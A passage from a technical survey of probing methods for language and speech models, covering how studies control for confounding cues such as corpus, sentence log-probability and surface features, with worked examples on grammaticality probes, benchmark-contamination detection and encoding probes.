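| From the nine corpora used in training | 0.446 | 0.587 | 0.141 |
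| From a corpus left out of training | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.043 |

On new corpora, the probes' advantage over three simple length features shrank by about 70%. Most of that advantage must therefore have come from patterns that don't carry over, such as the essay's language or topic. The corpora also differ in their usual level. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above B1, while more than three quarters of the essays in one English corpus are. According to the published counts, the corpus alone explains about 17% of the variance in level if we number the levels from one to five. The three length features don't include this cue.

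A conditional probe could include the corpus and the length features in its baseline and measure what the vectors add on familiar corpora. But it would remove only the cues the researchers listed. Testing on a new corpus also penalises a probe for relying on cues nobody thought of, so the two methods complement each other.

### Reversing the cue in the training data

Researchers can also train the probe on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, or predicts the opposite. Li and Kim (2026) did this for grammaticality in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Language models usually give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, so a grammaticality probe could succeed by detecting how probable a sentence is.

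Li and Kim used the plain form of the mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its centred vector points in the direction of this difference. They tested 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and trained each probe on sentences from datasets other than the test set. In the reversed condition, the grammatical training sentences came from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth.

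Suppose a vector holds two numbers. The first is +1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones, and the second is +s for probable sentences and −s for improbable ones. In the reversed training data the average vectors are (1, −s) and (−1, s), so the probe's direction is (2, −2s). An ordinary test sentence that is both grammatical and probable has the vector (1, s) and the score

2 × 1 − 2s × s = 2 − 2s²

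If s is 0.3, the score is 1.82 and the probe classifies the sentence correctly. If s is 1, the score is zero, and if s is larger, the probe classifies the sentence as ungrammatical. A probe that could detect only probability would get most ordinary sentences wrong. The test is demanding because a probe can fail it even when the vectors encode grammaticality.

In the experiment, reversing the link changed a model's average accuracy by between −3.2 and +6.1 points. Strengthening the natural link changed it by between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Probability therefore can't be the main source of the probes' success, but it may still contribute. Successful English probes in the five strongest models averaged only 66.6% accuracy, so a loss of 3 points would be almost a fifth of their margin over guessing.

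Li and Kim checked a second cue, plausibility. They trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, which reduced accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. However, 11% of the grammaticality probes also succeeded on contrasts unrelated to grammar, such as plausible against implausible events or true against false statements, compared with 56% on other grammatical contrasts. The direction for grammaticality therefore overlaps somewhat with a more general sense of whether a sentence is acceptable.

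This design shows whether a probe depends on the cue, but not how much the representation adds to it. Measuring that requires giving the probe both the cue and the representation. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took about 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained linear probes on vectors from six models, with and without the sentence's log-probability as an extra input, and tested them on three English benchmarks of grammaticality.

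The probe on the vectors alone did better than the log-probability alone, and adding the log-probability to the vectors brought no consistent improvement. That lack of improvement doesn't by itself show that the vectors contain anything besides probability, because adding the log-probability would also change nothing if the vectors encoded only probability. Wang and colleagues could predict much of the variation in the log-probability from the last token's vector, with an R² between 0.51 and 0.68.

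The conditional score subtracts the score of the cue instead of the score of the representation. It differs from the baselined score by what the cue adds to the representation, which Wang and colleagues found to be small and inconsistent. The conditional score must therefore be close to the baselined score, which is the ordinary difference between the probe and the log-probability. That difference was positive on the English benchmarks, so the vectors add some information beyond probability. The experiment needed only a different subtraction to be conditional probing, and in this case the simple baseline comparison was nearly as good.

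Although the probes were trained on crude errors such as random insertions and shuffles, they also worked on benchmarks written by linguists and, after training on English alone, on other languages. This suggests that they learned something broader than how to detect those errors. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC on Swedish was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for the log-probability.

### Random labels together with surface features

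Cues are hardest to rule out when the label only records which of two collections a text came from. *Excess Separability* studies one such case, benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. It uses a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model may have stored a trace of the suspect questions, or the two sets may differ in topic, style or date.

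An earlier probe-based detector illustrates the risk. It reached an AUROC of 0.70 on a benchmark whose two sets came from different periods, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on deliberately contaminated models, where both sets came from the same dataset.

The 2026 protocol therefore requires two controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels measure the accuracy that can arise by chance, and the strongest available classifier on surface features measures how well the text alone separates the two sets. Shuffled labels alone are not enough, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue. A probe that relies entirely on dates would still easily beat its shuffled version, as the instruction-conflict probes did even though metadata was also a strong predictor.

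The protocol then examines how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. It combines the layers' accuracies with weights that add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier to extract in deeper layers, so the protocol subtracts a baseline measured on placebo comparisons, where contamination cannot cause the change in accuracy.

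In simulations, the method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two accuracy points between the embedding layer and the best layer. On real language models, the placebo baseline was noisy, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the scores from shuffled labels. If the two sources of noise are independent, the combined standard deviation is between √(1 + 1.30²) = 1.64 and √(1 + 1.56²) = 1.85 times that of the shuffled-label scores alone. Including the baseline's noise raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

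The protocol detected no contamination, even in the models that had been deliberately contaminated. Its negative results are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. They also show that correcting for a cue can add so much uncertainty that the effect can no longer be detected.

The result is still a difference between separately estimated scores, though a carefully corrected one. A conditional probe would instead receive both the surface features and the vector, and researchers would compare it with a probe that receives only the surface features. Both probes would make predictions for the same held-out questions, so some of the noise from the choice of questions should cancel. The comparison would still need an error estimate, and it still wouldn't account for surface differences that the features don't capture.

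### Predicting the representation from several features

Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting the vector from known features. One reason for the reversal is that ordinary probe scores for different properties have no common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The higher score for the speaker doesn't mean that the speaker influences the vectors more, since the two tasks have different labels and may differ in difficulty.

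The encoding probe measures both on the same scale, by how much the unexplained share of the variance grows without each group of features:

contribution = (1 − R² without the group) − (1 − R² with all groups)

This is R² with the group minus R² without it. Up to a scaling factor, it is the conditional V-information that the group provides about the representation when the other features are known. The method therefore measures information beyond the listed cues, and it can control for several of them at once. Its results are also fairly stable across random seeds. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more seeds for two of the models, the 95% confidence intervals for differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide.

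As in conditional probing, "beyond the cue" means beyond what the chosen predictor can extract from the cue. Shen and colleagues represent words with fastText embeddings and use linear regression. Part-of-speech tags can then improve the prediction by supplying a word's usual category in a form the regression can use more easily, even if BERT's vector contains no information from the context. This may partly explain the contribution of syntax to BERT's vectors found in the earlier comparison of layers.

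Shen and colleagues describe conditional probing as a comparison between the representation alone and the representation paired with a control variable such as word identity. That comparison measures what word identity adds to the representation, like the extra log-probability in the grammaticality probes. The 2021 definition compares the paired input with word identity alone to measure what the representation adds.

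The encoding probe doesn't replace this second measurement, because a feature can account for very little of a vector's variance and still be easy to extract. Suppose a vector has 100 numbers with equal variance. Ninety-nine depend only on the word type, and the last is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. If the regression includes the word type, adding the noun/verb tag can explain at most another 1% of the variance. But a linear probe given the word type can use the last number to tag every ambiguous word correctly, which gives the highest possible conditional score.
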